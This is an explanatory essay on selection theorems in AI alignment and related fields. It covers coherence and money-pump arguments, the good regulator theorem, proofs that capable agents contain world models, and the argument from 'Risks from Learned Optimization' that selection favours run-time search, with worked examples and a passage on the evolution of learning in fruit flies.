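# Selection theorems and competition: when selection for performance produces agents that reason and model others

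## What is a selection theorem, and why might competition matter?

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kind of agent that a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. An agent here is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a bacterium, a stock trader or a chess program. A selection process is anything that keeps or strengthens some systems and drops or weakens others according to a score. Evolution selects organisms by reproductive success, markets select traders by profit, and neural-network training selects settings of a network's internal parameters by performance on the training task.

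Researchers who work on selection theorems try to infer something about a system's internal structure from only the process that selected it. In particular, they want to know whether selection for performance produces agents that model their surroundings and reason about them, or whether ready-made responses can perform just as well. The answer may depend on whether the candidates compete with one another.

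### The type signature of an agent

The term "selection theorem" comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) starts with the problem that theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but disagree about what the outcomes are. Some mathematical results define utility over the payoffs of bets, AI researchers often define it over whole states of the world, and human goals seem to concern things like friendship that exist only in a person's picture of the world. Wentworth proposed to settle such questions by asking which kinds of goals and agents selection would produce.

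Wentworth calls the answer an agent's "type signature". In programming, a function's type signature is the kind of data it takes in and the kind it returns. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a plain-language account of the programme, gives the example of "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which are different functions with the same signature because both turn a real number into a real number. Wentworth divides an agent's signature into representation, interfaces and embedding. Representation covers the agent's high-level parts and the data structure that describes each one. Interfaces are what passes between the parts, and between the agent and its environment. Embedding is how this abstract description relates to the neurons or transistors that carry it out.

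The plain-language account illustrates this with two floor-cleaning robots. Robot A prefers polished floors until it has polished one, then prefers the floor without polish, so it spends the day applying polish and taking it off. If someone holds a photograph of another room in front of its camera, it behaves as though it were in that room. Robot B ranks rooms consistently and remembers where it is, so it tries to look around the photograph. An engineer who keeps the better cleaner each time will gradually move towards designs like B. B's advantage depends on the job, though. Robot A relies only on what its camera currently shows, which would be enough in the video game *Pac-Man*, where the screen shows everything a player needs to know.

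Signatures can also be written as formulas. Wentworth's follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), starts with one from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, (A → B) → A. A stands for actions and B for their outcomes, so A → B is a model of which outcome each action leads to. The whole formula describes something that takes in such a model and returns an action. A chess program that looks ahead has an obvious part that corresponds to A → B, unlike a thermostat that switches on below 18 degrees.

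A selection theorem takes some parts of the signature as premises and derives others. A reader reviewing Wentworth's original post compares this to the result in computer science that any method of sorting *n* items by comparing pairs needs, in the worst case, on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons. A good selection theorem would similarly constrain every successful agent, however it was built. The reviewer also doubts that "agent" is the right category, since a language model trained only to predict text is a powerful product of selection but does not fit the traditional picture of an agent.

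### A trader who runs out of money

The best-known examples are coherence theorems, which apply to agents that interact with their environment only through bets whose possible outcomes are fixed in advance. One strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. According to the theorems, any strategy that no other strategy dominates is equivalent in behaviour to maximising expected utility, which means weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total.

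The intuition comes from the money pump argument. Suppose a trader prefers asset A to asset B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a little to swap for the one they prefer. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a professor with such cyclic preferences over three job contracts. A dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the professor is back to the original contract and $60 poorer. At the same price, the trader would lose $60 every round. Traders with a consistent ranking don't lose money this way, so over time their share of the capital grows and the trader with cyclic preferences goes bankrupt.

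Gustafsson shows that the simple version of the argument fails against someone with foresight. A professor who knows the whole sequence of offers can reason backwards from the last one. Buying the second swap would lead to buying the third, which would leave the professor with the original contract and less money. The professor therefore accepts the first swap, refuses the second and keeps a contract that is preferable to the original. Gustafsson then constructs other sequences of offers that work even against a person with foresight.

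The money-pump argument also assumes that someone is there to exploit the inconsistent trader, and this gap matters more for selection. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) analyses an economy in which consumers may have quite unusual preferences, and proves that in competitive equilibrium none of them makes a sequence of trades that strictly shrinks their holdings. A monopolist could exploit these consumers, but competition among sellers removes the profit from doing so. More competition can therefore reduce the penalty for inconsistency.

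Researchers also dispute whether the general claim is a theorem. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false. A reply, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states precisely the claim that only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies, and proves it false in general. Wentworth's own survey, *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), lists several implicit assumptions, including that there is a money-like resource and that the agent has no internal state affecting its preferences. Financial markets are the standard example of a system that nobody can money-pump, yet they generally don't behave like a single utility maximiser, because they have internal state that no one can bet on.

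The example supports only the conclusion that selection removes certain inconsistencies where there is something like money and someone ready to take it. This is still far from selecting for reasoning, because a trader can avoid the money pump without thinking, by following a printed list of consistently ranked prices.

### The best design and the design that selection finds

The money-pump argument doesn't describe how traders enter a market, copy each other or go out of business. Wentworth allows a selection theorem to leave out the selection process and state only a property of the best designs, or of most good designs. Linking such a theorem to selection then takes a separate premise, which Wentworth states for coherence theorems in the survey. If the available strategies are varied enough, and the selection process can find the strategies that dominate, one should expect it to end up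 near the behaviour the theorem describes.

The Kelly criterion, a result about gambling, comes closer to being about selection itself. Suppose agents make a series of independent bets and can stake up to their whole wealth on each one. With probability 1, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the highest long-run growth rate. The result identifies who will eventually hold most of the money, but gives no reason why anyone ought to care about the logarithm of their wealth.

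The premise that selection can find a design is a strong assumption for richer designs. Evolution and gradient descent (the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce error) both work by local change. Wentworth notes that selection cannot reach a design, however good, if everything nearby scores badly. For example, selection may never find a brilliant general reasoner that works only when a thousand parts fit exactly. Wentworth therefore expects the useful theorems to concern optima that are "broad", meaning that small changes to the design reduce performance only slightly, and "robust", meaning that small lasting changes to the environment reduce performance only slightly.

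Recent work has made the programme more quantitative. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves theorems about a policy, which is a rule that maps what an agent has observed, and its current goal if it has one, to its next action. A policy may be a table of responses or an elaborate calculation, and it may involve chance. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best achievable performance. Nayebi uses a normalised version,

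δ = 1 − V / V*,

where V is the policy's probability of success and V* the highest probability any policy could reach. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and the agent 60%, its regret is 0.25. A world model is information held by the agent that suffices to predict what follows from its actions. It need not look like a map or a simulation.

Nayebi shows that low average regret on suitable tasks forces an agent to hold such information. The theorems have to exclude tests where one answer is almost always correct, because an agent that gives that answer every time has very low regret without modelling anything. The structure that selection requires therefore depends on which distinctions the tasks reward. This leaves open where demanding tasks come from when nobody designs them.

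### Harris's conjecture

One answer appeared in October 2021, in the comments on Wentworth's follow-up post. Wentworth and a commenter, Edouard Harris, had been discussing how option prices reveal the probabilities a market assigns to future stock prices. Harris attributed this to the immediate reward for pricing an option correctly and to the many rounds of selection that the people with most of the money had already survived. He then wondered to what extent any selection mechanism eventually produces agents with general reasoning abilities, if the individuals under selection compete closely enough. Even if their environment starts out simple, he reasoned, after a few rounds of interaction most of the complexity each individual perceives will come from its competitors. Harris allowed for exceptions, noting that "training a neural net is a form of selection without competition". The thread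 ends with his comment, without a reply from Wentworth.

Harris offered this as a passing thought, without a proof or a definition of "general reasoning". It contains three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

The opening claim is that rivals make the environment complex. Chess makes this somewhat plausible, since its rules fit on a page and the difficulty comes from an opponent who chooses each reply. But rivals add only as much complexity as they have themselves. If selection leaves them all with the same routine, they become predictable. They can also keep changing without becoming harder to compete against. Nolfi and Pagliuca, in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, describe limit cycles in which evolving agents discover, forget and rediscover similar strategies.

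Whether fixed responses can cope with this complexity depends on the game, the other players and what the score rewards. In rock-paper-scissors, a zero-sum game (one player's gain is exactly the other's loss), a player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against every opponent. This policy needs no memory and no opponent model, meaning information for predicting what the other player will do. But if some opponents favour rock, a player who notices will score more than the random player, and selection for total winnings may then eliminate the random player.

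The boldest claim is that when stored responses fall short, selection will produce general reasoning, the ability to work out good actions in situations that never arose during selection. But a population could instead accumulate specialised tricks, each suited to a current rival, much as a chess player can improve by memorising replies to the openings that opponents actually use. Selection rewards only performance against the opponents encountered. General reasoning can win only if it needs fewer resources than the growing collection of tricks or adjusts faster, and if it can be reached through small steps.

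### Three kinds of selection

The word "competition" covers two arrangements that differ in what a candidate's score depends on, and only one of them can do what Harris describes.

In fixed-score selection, each candidate *x* receives a score f(*x*) that depends only on that candidate. Ordinary neural-network training is an example. The network predicts the next word or labels a picture, and the training procedure measures its error, which doesn't depend on any other network's behaviour.

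Competition for limited places adds a cut-off. An evolutionary program might test a hundred maze-solving robots on the same twenty mazes, keep the best ten and breed the next hundred from them. Each robot's survival then depends on the others, because the cut-off is the tenth-best score, which rises as the population improves. But each robot's score is still f(*x*), so a robot that solves more mazes than another ranks higher in every possible population. The mazes don't change, and no robot ever perceives a competitor. Keeping only five robots, or one, would make selection harsher without adding anything to the robots' environment.

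In interactive competition, the score is f(*x*, *P*), where *P* is the population of other candidates, themselves under selection. For example, in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved control programs for simulated vehicles that play tag, and scored each program by its play against several opponents drawn at random from the same evolving population. Play was very poor at first, but it improved as slightly better strategies began to exploit the weaknesses of others. In a setting like this, the ranking of two candidates can reverse when the population changes. In rock-paper-scissors, rock does better than paper against a population of scissors players but worse against a population of rock players.

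Harris's argument depends on what an individual perceives, so it requires interactive competition. Rivals must appear in an agent's observations or alter the results of its actions, and they must also be changing under selection. An opponent whose program never changes is part of a fixed environment, however well it plays.

Harris's exemption for neural networks holds for the usual way of training them, but it comes from the score rather than from anything about networks themselves. In self-play, a network trains against current or past copies of itself, so its results depend on opponents that improve as it does. Conversely, some selection that looks competitive has a fixed score. For example, gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion at odds set from outside end up with different shares of the total wealth, but none of them affects how fast another's money grows.

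### How a selection theorem can fail

To make the conjecture testable, we have to specify the parts of a selection theorem: a selection pressure, a class of environments, and a constraint that the selected agents must meet. The pressure can be a mechanism, such as natural selection or gradient descent, or just a criterion, such as never accepting a sure loss. A mechanism always implies some criterion, but the reverse isn't true, so anyone who applies a theorem based on a criterion alone to a real system has to show separately that something in that system enforces it. The money-pump story doesn't show this, because it lacks an exploiter to enforce the criterion.

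A selection theorem must cover environments varied enough that every weakness it rules out lowers performance in some situation, because selection won't remove an inconsistency that never does. Requiring more situations makes the theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, since the real environment must then contain all of them.

Constraints on the agent also differ in strength. A behavioural constraint concerns what the agent does, for example that it acts as though it maximised expected utility. A stronger, structural constraint concerns how the agent works internally, for example that it has a separate component for its world model. Structural results will usually have to be probabilistic, because almost any selection process can by chance produce an ad hoc design that performs well without the structure. At best, one can prove that such designs are rare among those that selection produces.

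One way to challenge a structural theorem by experiment is to run the selection process many times and count how often good performers lack the predicted structure. If the proof assumes that selection samples designs in a certain way, one can also check whether the real process samples them differently or reaches designs that the proof left out. One can also accept the theorem but show that it doesn't apply, because selection in the case at hand works by another mechanism.

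Harris's conjecture is vulnerable on all these points. It covers "any selection mechanism", but evolution and gradient descent may well differ in which designs they can reach. It gives no scale for "tight enough". "General reasoning" could be a behavioural constraint, tested by giving the selected agents unfamiliar opponents or problems, or a structural one, which would require looking inside them. The behavioural reading is easier to check, but performance against the rivals an agent developed alongside does not settle it, since a large enough collection of tricks would produce the same results. If a single contest produced a general reasoner, we still wouldn't know how often such contests do. A contest that produced only specialists would count against "any", though rivalry could still make general reasoning more likely.

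## Does good performance force an agent to contain a model of its world?

The idea that control requires a model is much older than Wentworth's programme. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any successful controller, including the brain, must build a model, but they proved something much weaker. Later researchers obtained stronger results by demanding more of the controller, particularly by giving it many different tasks. These later theorems concern one agent in an environment without adapting rivals, so they indicate how much modelling could arise without competition.

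### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state S, such as the weather outside a house, and a regulator responds with R, such as a heater setting. S and R together determine an outcome Z, here the indoor temperature. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, which measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state in one fixed way, so R is a function of S. They count such a regulator as a model of the system.

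To prove the theorem, suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out, so the original regulator was not optimal. Any remaining randomness makes no difference to the outcome, and Conant and Ashby discard it as unnecessary complexity. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets the main outcome with probability 5/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits, compared with zero without the coin toss.

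This argument doesn't require the response to vary with the state. Suppose a cellar has a shutter, and closing it holds the temperature at 12 degrees in any weather. A regulator that keeps the shutter closed achieves zero entropy without randomness, so it satisfies the theorem. Its response is a function of the weather only in the sense that f(x) = 5 is a function of x. Nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at the shutter, and the regulator would work just as well without a sensor.

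The definition of a model is also too generous because Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator see the state of the system directly, so a regulator that merely copies its input counts as a model. The proof also calls a regulator "good" if it keeps entropy low, even when the outcome isn't useful. Harwood repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which meets this standard. Harwood's follow-up, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), adds that the result may help to characterise how agents behave but gives no information about their internal structure.

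Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that a good regulator must have a model, but change what counts as a model. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment can start in some condition from which they never leave a "good" region, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, though. For the closed shutter, the belief could be that the weather might be anything. Allowing trivial beliefs lets the theorem cover the simple robots in artificial-life research that do their jobs with no apparent model, but it also means that the theorem implies very little about any particular regulator.

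### A note for a question nobody has asked yet

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) took the opposite approach and made the task harder. In its version, nicknamed the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first receives data X about a hidden state S and stores a summary M. It then receives Y, which determines the game it has to play, and must choose its response using only M and Y.

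Suppose a forecaster reads the instruments in the morning, writes a note and throws the readings away. In the afternoon, a customer offers a bet on rain. If every customer offers even odds, the note only needs to contain "rain" or "no rain", since a 60% chance and a 90% chance call for the same bet. If customers offer all sorts of odds, the note has to distinguish 60% from 90%, because at some odds the forecaster should bet on rain if the chance is 90% but against it if the chance is 60%.

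Wentworth's theorem generalises this. Suppose that for any two different probability distributions over S, the optimal play differs in at least one possible game. Then an optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must store some encoding of the posterior distribution P(S | X), the probability of each state given the data, and nothing more. If it merged two sets of readings that give different probabilities, it would perform worse in at least one game. Distinguishing sets that give the same probabilities would waste memory, because the same play is optimal for both in every game.

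This argument does not apply to the closed shutter because its task never changes. The theorem also requires that the regulator play optimally, that it keep information from one stage to the next, and that selection penalize storage enough to remove everything superfluous. Evolved and trained systems meet these conditions only roughly. The theorem also assumes a separate memory from the start, so it shows what such a memory must contain but does not show that selection would create one.

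Control engineers routinely use a narrower result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. If a controller must cancel a disturbance or follow a signal exactly, even when the engineer's description of the machine is slightly wrong, it must reproduce the process that generates the disturbance or signal. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) states more precisely that the controller must contain all of the signal generator's unstable dynamics. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls integral control the clearest success of this theory. Suppose a heater has to offset a steady draught. An integral controller keeps a running total of past errors and heats in proportion to it. While the room is too cold, the total grows. Once the error is zero, the total and the heat stay constant, at the level that offsets the draught. The running total works as a model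 of a constant disturbance, dθ/dt = 0, and contains no information about anything else in the room.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that also relies on varied tasks, like the forecaster's varied customers, but does not require perfect play or minimal memory. The theorem addresses an old dispute in AI about whether flexible behaviour needs a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour can come from acting and sensing without any internal representation. Many modern systems are similarly "model-free" and learn what to do without an explicit component that predicts consequences.

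The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. If it takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with a fixed probability P. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with bounded error.

The agent receives a goal. The simplest goal is to reach some state, either immediately or eventually. A sequence of *n* such sub-goals has depth *n*. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth *n*, meaning its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

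Richens and colleagues show how to recover the probabilities by giving the agent carefully chosen either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose a robot stands in front of a door with a worn button that opens the door on half of all presses. To find this probability from the robot's choices alone, a researcher gives the robot the goal of either raising its left arm, pressing the button 25 times and getting at most *k* openings, or raising its right arm, pressing the button 25 times and getting more than *k*. Raising an arm commits the robot to one alternative and has no other effect.

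A perfect robot raises whichever arm goes with the more likely alternative. When *k* is 0 it raises the right arm, since at least one opening in 25 presses is almost certain, and when *k* is 25 it raises the left. The switch must come near the median number of openings, so here the robot first raises its left arm at *k* = 12 or 13. Dividing that *k* by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, close to the true value of 0.5. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

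Each press takes two sub-goals, one for reaching and pressing the button and one for the result. The choice of arm adds one more, so 25 presses correspond to a depth of 51.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be. At every *k*, the alternative it picks must be at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the other. A standard inequality on how much probability can lie far from the average then gives the bound

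|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P̂ is the estimate. For the perfect robot at the door, P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, so the error is at most √(0.5/50) = √0.01 = 0.1. The robot in the example did considerably better than this guarantee.

The bound tightens as the agent handles longer goals, even if it is quite bad at them. An agent with a failure rate of 0.75, which guarantees only a quarter of the best achievable success, still has an error of at most 0.1 if it can manage this at depth 201. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the button opened the door on 1% of presses, the bound at depth 51 with no failures would be about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent could be very capable by this standard and still treat the door opening as impossible.

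The proof works even if the agent is good at only about *n* of these either-or goals for each transition. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent can master some sets of simple tasks only if its policy contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any other task in the same environment.

Richens and colleagues measure success in the actual environment, so the probabilities they recover have to be approximately true. The coherence theorems don't guarantee this. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, for example, assigns an agent beliefs and a utility function that together account for its choices, but the beliefs may be wildly wrong. One can even fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random.

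The same paper also shows that a myopic agent, one whose goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, can be optimal even if its policy places no limit on any transition probability. Suppose one button opens a door more often than another. The agent should press the better button whether the probabilities are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so its choice reveals which button is better but not the probabilities. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, and the agent's choice doesn't reveal even a ranking. A model becomes necessary only when goals extend over several steps.

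### An experiment on agents that break the rules

Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of random wandering between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then asked simpler questions than the proof uses, about runs of successes and runs of failures. An agent that would rather bet on two failures in a row than on one success, but on one success rather than three failures in a row, acts as though the probability of success is between about 0.32 and 0.38.

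Every agent failed completely at some goals, which by the definition above makes its failure rate 1 and the theorem's bound worthless. The recovered models were accurate anyway. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 when the questions went to depth 10, and 0.031 at depth 200. The error fell roughly as *n* to the power −1/2, the same rate as in the bound, where *n* is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret to 0.04. For agents trained on only 500 steps, deeper questions helped little, reducing the error from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 200, probably because these agents were themselves mistaken about the environment and more questions could not correct that.

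Each agent in the experiment estimated the transition probabilities from its training record and planned with them. The agents therefore already had a model, and the experiment doesn't show that a model-free agent would develop one. Because the extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, the result is evidence that the procedure works in a small environment, even on agents with serious gaps in their abilities.

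### New goals and new environments

The 2025 theorem follows an earlier one about agents that must cope with changes in the environment instead of the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data if it has limited regret under a large set of changes to that process, called "distributional shifts". The model becomes exact if the agent is optimal. Besides correlations, a causal model specifies how each variable would respond if something interfered with the others.

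Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together when a robot presses a switch. The robot can pursue any goal involving them without knowing which one sets off the other, but it needs to know this to predict whether the fan will still come on if someone removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. So the range of situations that selection covers affects what kind of model an agent needs, as well as how accurate the model must be.

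### Average performance, chance and memory

A limit on failure at every single goal is a lot to ask, and the agents in the experiment didn't meet it. Nayebi therefore assumes only that regret is low on average over a set of tasks, and allows the agent to choose at random. The proof reduces prediction to bets. Suppose an agent must bet on or against some event, so that the two bets have probabilities of winning that add up to 1. Let *m*, the margin, be how far these probabilities are from one half. The better bet then wins with probability ½ + m and the worse with ½ − m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*, it gives up 2mw of its chance of winning. Dividing by the best achievable chance, ½ + m, gives its regret:

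δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the better bet wins 90% of the time, *m* is 0.4, and an agent with a regret of 0.05 makes the wrong bet about 5.6% of the time. If the better bet wins 51% of the time, an agent that always made the wrong one would have a regret of just 0.04. Low regret therefore forces the agent to get clear-cut bets right but barely constrains its choices when the bets are close to a coin flip.

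Applying this to either-or goals like those at the door again recovers the transition probabilities. The limit on the average error has two main parts, one that shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts and one that is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink. With an average regret of 0.05, and a margin of 0.25 as the threshold for a clear-cut bet, the second part is 0.075 however many attempts the goals involve. It remains because an agent can do well on average while failing completely on a few transitions, and its policy may contain no information about those.

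Nayebi's theorem on memory applies where the agent cannot see the whole state of its environment. For example, a robot might be in a corridor that looks the same whether it arrived by turning left or right. The door ahead is locked with probability 0.9 after a left turn and 0.1 after a right turn. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must bet the same way on the door after both. It then wins half its bets on average, however it bets, when it could have won 90%, so its average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. In general, if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite confident bets, an agent that merges them in memory has an average regret of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ) on those bets, where γ is the smallest margin involved. An agent with lower regret must distinguish the histories in memory. The hidden difference could also be which strategy a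 rival is following.

A corollary covers environments that switch between regimes. If the same question calls for opposite confident bets in two regimes, and the current observation doesn't show which regime is active, a low-regret agent must track the regime in memory. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to the functional role of emotions, but the corollary requires only that the memory distinguish the regimes.

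An agent can distinguish histories without knowing the probabilities of events. Bets at even odds reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half, and Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such bets can leave the underlying probabilities undetermined. The remedy, as with the forecaster, is to have the agent choose between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance λ of winning, while the experimenter varies λ. An agent with low regret must switch to the ticket when λ passes the probability of the event, so the switching point reveals that probability.

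Even a perfect record of this kind leaves some questions unanswerable. Suppose a lamp has two buttons and lights up half the time whichever one a person presses. A hidden coin toss alone might decide the result, or the lamp might light on heads for one button and on tails for the other, so that pressing the other button would have reversed the result. Both mechanisms give the same probabilities for every action. Low regret therefore doesn't require the agent to know the answer to counterfactual questions, such as whether the lamp would have lit if the person had pressed the other button.

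### When the goal refers to something the agent cannot see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that may choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tosses a coin on every either-or goal picks the better alternative half the time, so it always achieves at least half of the best possible success, yet its choices contain no information about the environment. Below one half, the environment's probabilities are recoverable, although the guarantee is looser than for agents that don't randomise.

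For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough to recover the probabilities. The error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, which is faster than in the original guarantee, and the set of goals is far smaller.

The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. Cifuentes proves that the recovery still works when the agent cannot see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. But Nayebi argues that low regret under partial observation does not in general reveal the true transition probabilities. The two claims are compatible because Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the hidden states. The agent has to bet on events it may never be able to observe, and it can achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concerned only its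 own observations would not need to know the underlying world.

The proof also gives the agent unlimited time. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it has made the required attempts and still perform optimally. It needs knowledge only for that first choice, when it must compare two probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if goals rewarded speed. Most natural and artificial selection rewards speed and scores candidates on what happens to them, so Nayebi's version seems closer to the conditions under which real agents develop.

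### A model in the policy and a model in use

In the theorems of Richens, Nayebi and Cifuentes, the model is something an outsider can compute from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, even though nothing in it predicts or compares anything. A researcher who looked up the table's choices about the worn button would find the same switching point as in a robot that calculates its answers. Low regret on many goals therefore shows that the information is there. It doesn't establish general reasoning, and whether it amounts to agency is a separate question.

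The theorems also assume that the environment's rules stay fixed. The robot's 25 presses measure a single probability only if the button doesn't wear out further during the test. A rival with a fixed strategy counts as part of the environment, but a rival that learns changes the probabilities the agent is supposed to have captured. Nayebi's corollary on regimes covers changes only between conditions for which the tests already have well-defined probabilities. None of the theorems describes an environment whose rules keep changing because other candidates are adapting to the agent.

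The largest gap is that the theorems assume an agent that already performs well over a broad range of goals, without showing that evolution or gradient descent would produce one. Richens and colleagues suggest that nature might select for world models even without social complexity, because an animal that had to solve varied multi-step problems at the first attempt or die would need one. But this assumes that survival depends on such a range of problems. Where it depends on one short task, or on many tasks that all reward the same response, selection can stop at something like the closed shutter.

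## When does selection favour working things out on the spot over fixed responses?

The theorems on world models do not distinguish between an agent that calculates its answers and one that looks them up in an enormous table. But the selection process would have to fill in that table. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that as the number of situations grows, it takes less work to select a system that finds the answers itself.

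"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. An optimiser produced by a selection process is called a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser".

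### Where the work gets done

Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a good strategy in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate strategies, so finding the one good strategy among 1,024 takes ten bits. The selection process can do this work in advance, or the selected system can do it at run time, while it is in use. As Wentworth restates the argument, choices made during selection have to serve every environment the system may meet, while choices made at run time can depend on what the system has observed in its current environment. It is better to leave a choice until run time when the best option varies a lot and the observations help to predict it.

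A simple formula expresses the trade-off. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different strategy. The selection process has P bits of work to spend. Building a system that can do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of them, and the process divides the rest among the N situations. The total work that goes into each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

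Suppose the selection process needs 100 bits to produce each bit of run-time search, so f(x) = 100x. With 10 situations, using those 100 bits for ready-made responses would contribute 10 bits to each situation, compared with one bit from search. With 1,000 situations, ready-made responses would contribute only a tenth of a bit to each, so search is ten times as productive. The two options are equally productive at 100 situations.

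Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model. It assumes that a response tuned for one situation is useless in any other, that building a searcher takes the same effort however many situations there are, and that the selection process finds the best division of labour. The "Gooder Regulator" theorem captures only part of the argument, because it relies on a somewhat artificial limit on memory and contains no selection process. Wentworth thinks the argument still needs to be fully formalised.

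### A robot and a building full of doors

Suppose a robot carries post across an office building every morning. A guard may lock any of the building's doors overnight, and the robot receives a list of the locked ones before it sets off. One design stores a route for every possible list. Another stores a floor plan and a general procedure for finding routes. Each stored route takes 20 bits, and the plan and procedure together take 8,000.

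| Doors | Possible lists | Stored routes | Procedure and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 640 bits | 8,000 bits |
| 8 | 256 | 5,120 bits | 8,000 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 bits | 8,000 bits |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 21 million bits | 8,000 bits |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 21 billion bits | 8,000 bits |

Each extra door doubles the size of the table, which becomes larger than the procedure at nine doors. The procedure hardly grows, although a real floor plan would need a few more bits per door.

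The table is also harder to select. If the selection process tests each robot on 1,000 mornings in a building with 20 doors, it samples less than a tenth of a percent of the possible lists, so it can't reward correct entries for the others. A procedure that works on those 1,000 mornings because it finds routes will also work on the other lists.

Search can save space even when the environment never varies. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single maze so long that a list of every turn takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. A selection process that favours short descriptions might then produce the general solver, even though it tested candidates on only one maze. They suggest that evolution has some pressure towards short descriptions, because it selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. Gradient descent sets each connection in a network directly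 and has no such bottleneck.

### Instinct and learning in fruit flies

Biologists have studied a similar trade-off between instinct and learning. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) describes two extremes. If an environment never changes, inherited behaviour is enough, and any resources spent on learning are wasted. If the past and present give no information about the future, there is nothing to learn. In a 1991 model by the behavioural ecologist David Stephens, learning is favoured between these extremes, when the best action changes between generations but stays the same within a lifetime. An animal's inherited preferences are then out of date, but what it learns early in life remains useful.

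Suppose a fly can lay its eggs at a site that smells of orange or one that smells of pineapple. If orange is the better site 80% of the time, and the fly's early experience correctly indicates the better site 70% of the time, an inherited preference for orange is right more often than learning. If orange is better only half the time, the inherited preference is right 50% of the time, while learning is still right 70% of the time. So a changeable environment favours learning only if experience is more reliable than an inherited preference, and by enough to outweigh the disadvantages of learning.

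This is difficult to test by comparing wild species. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that such comparisons depend on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) instead controlled the pattern of change in a laboratory.

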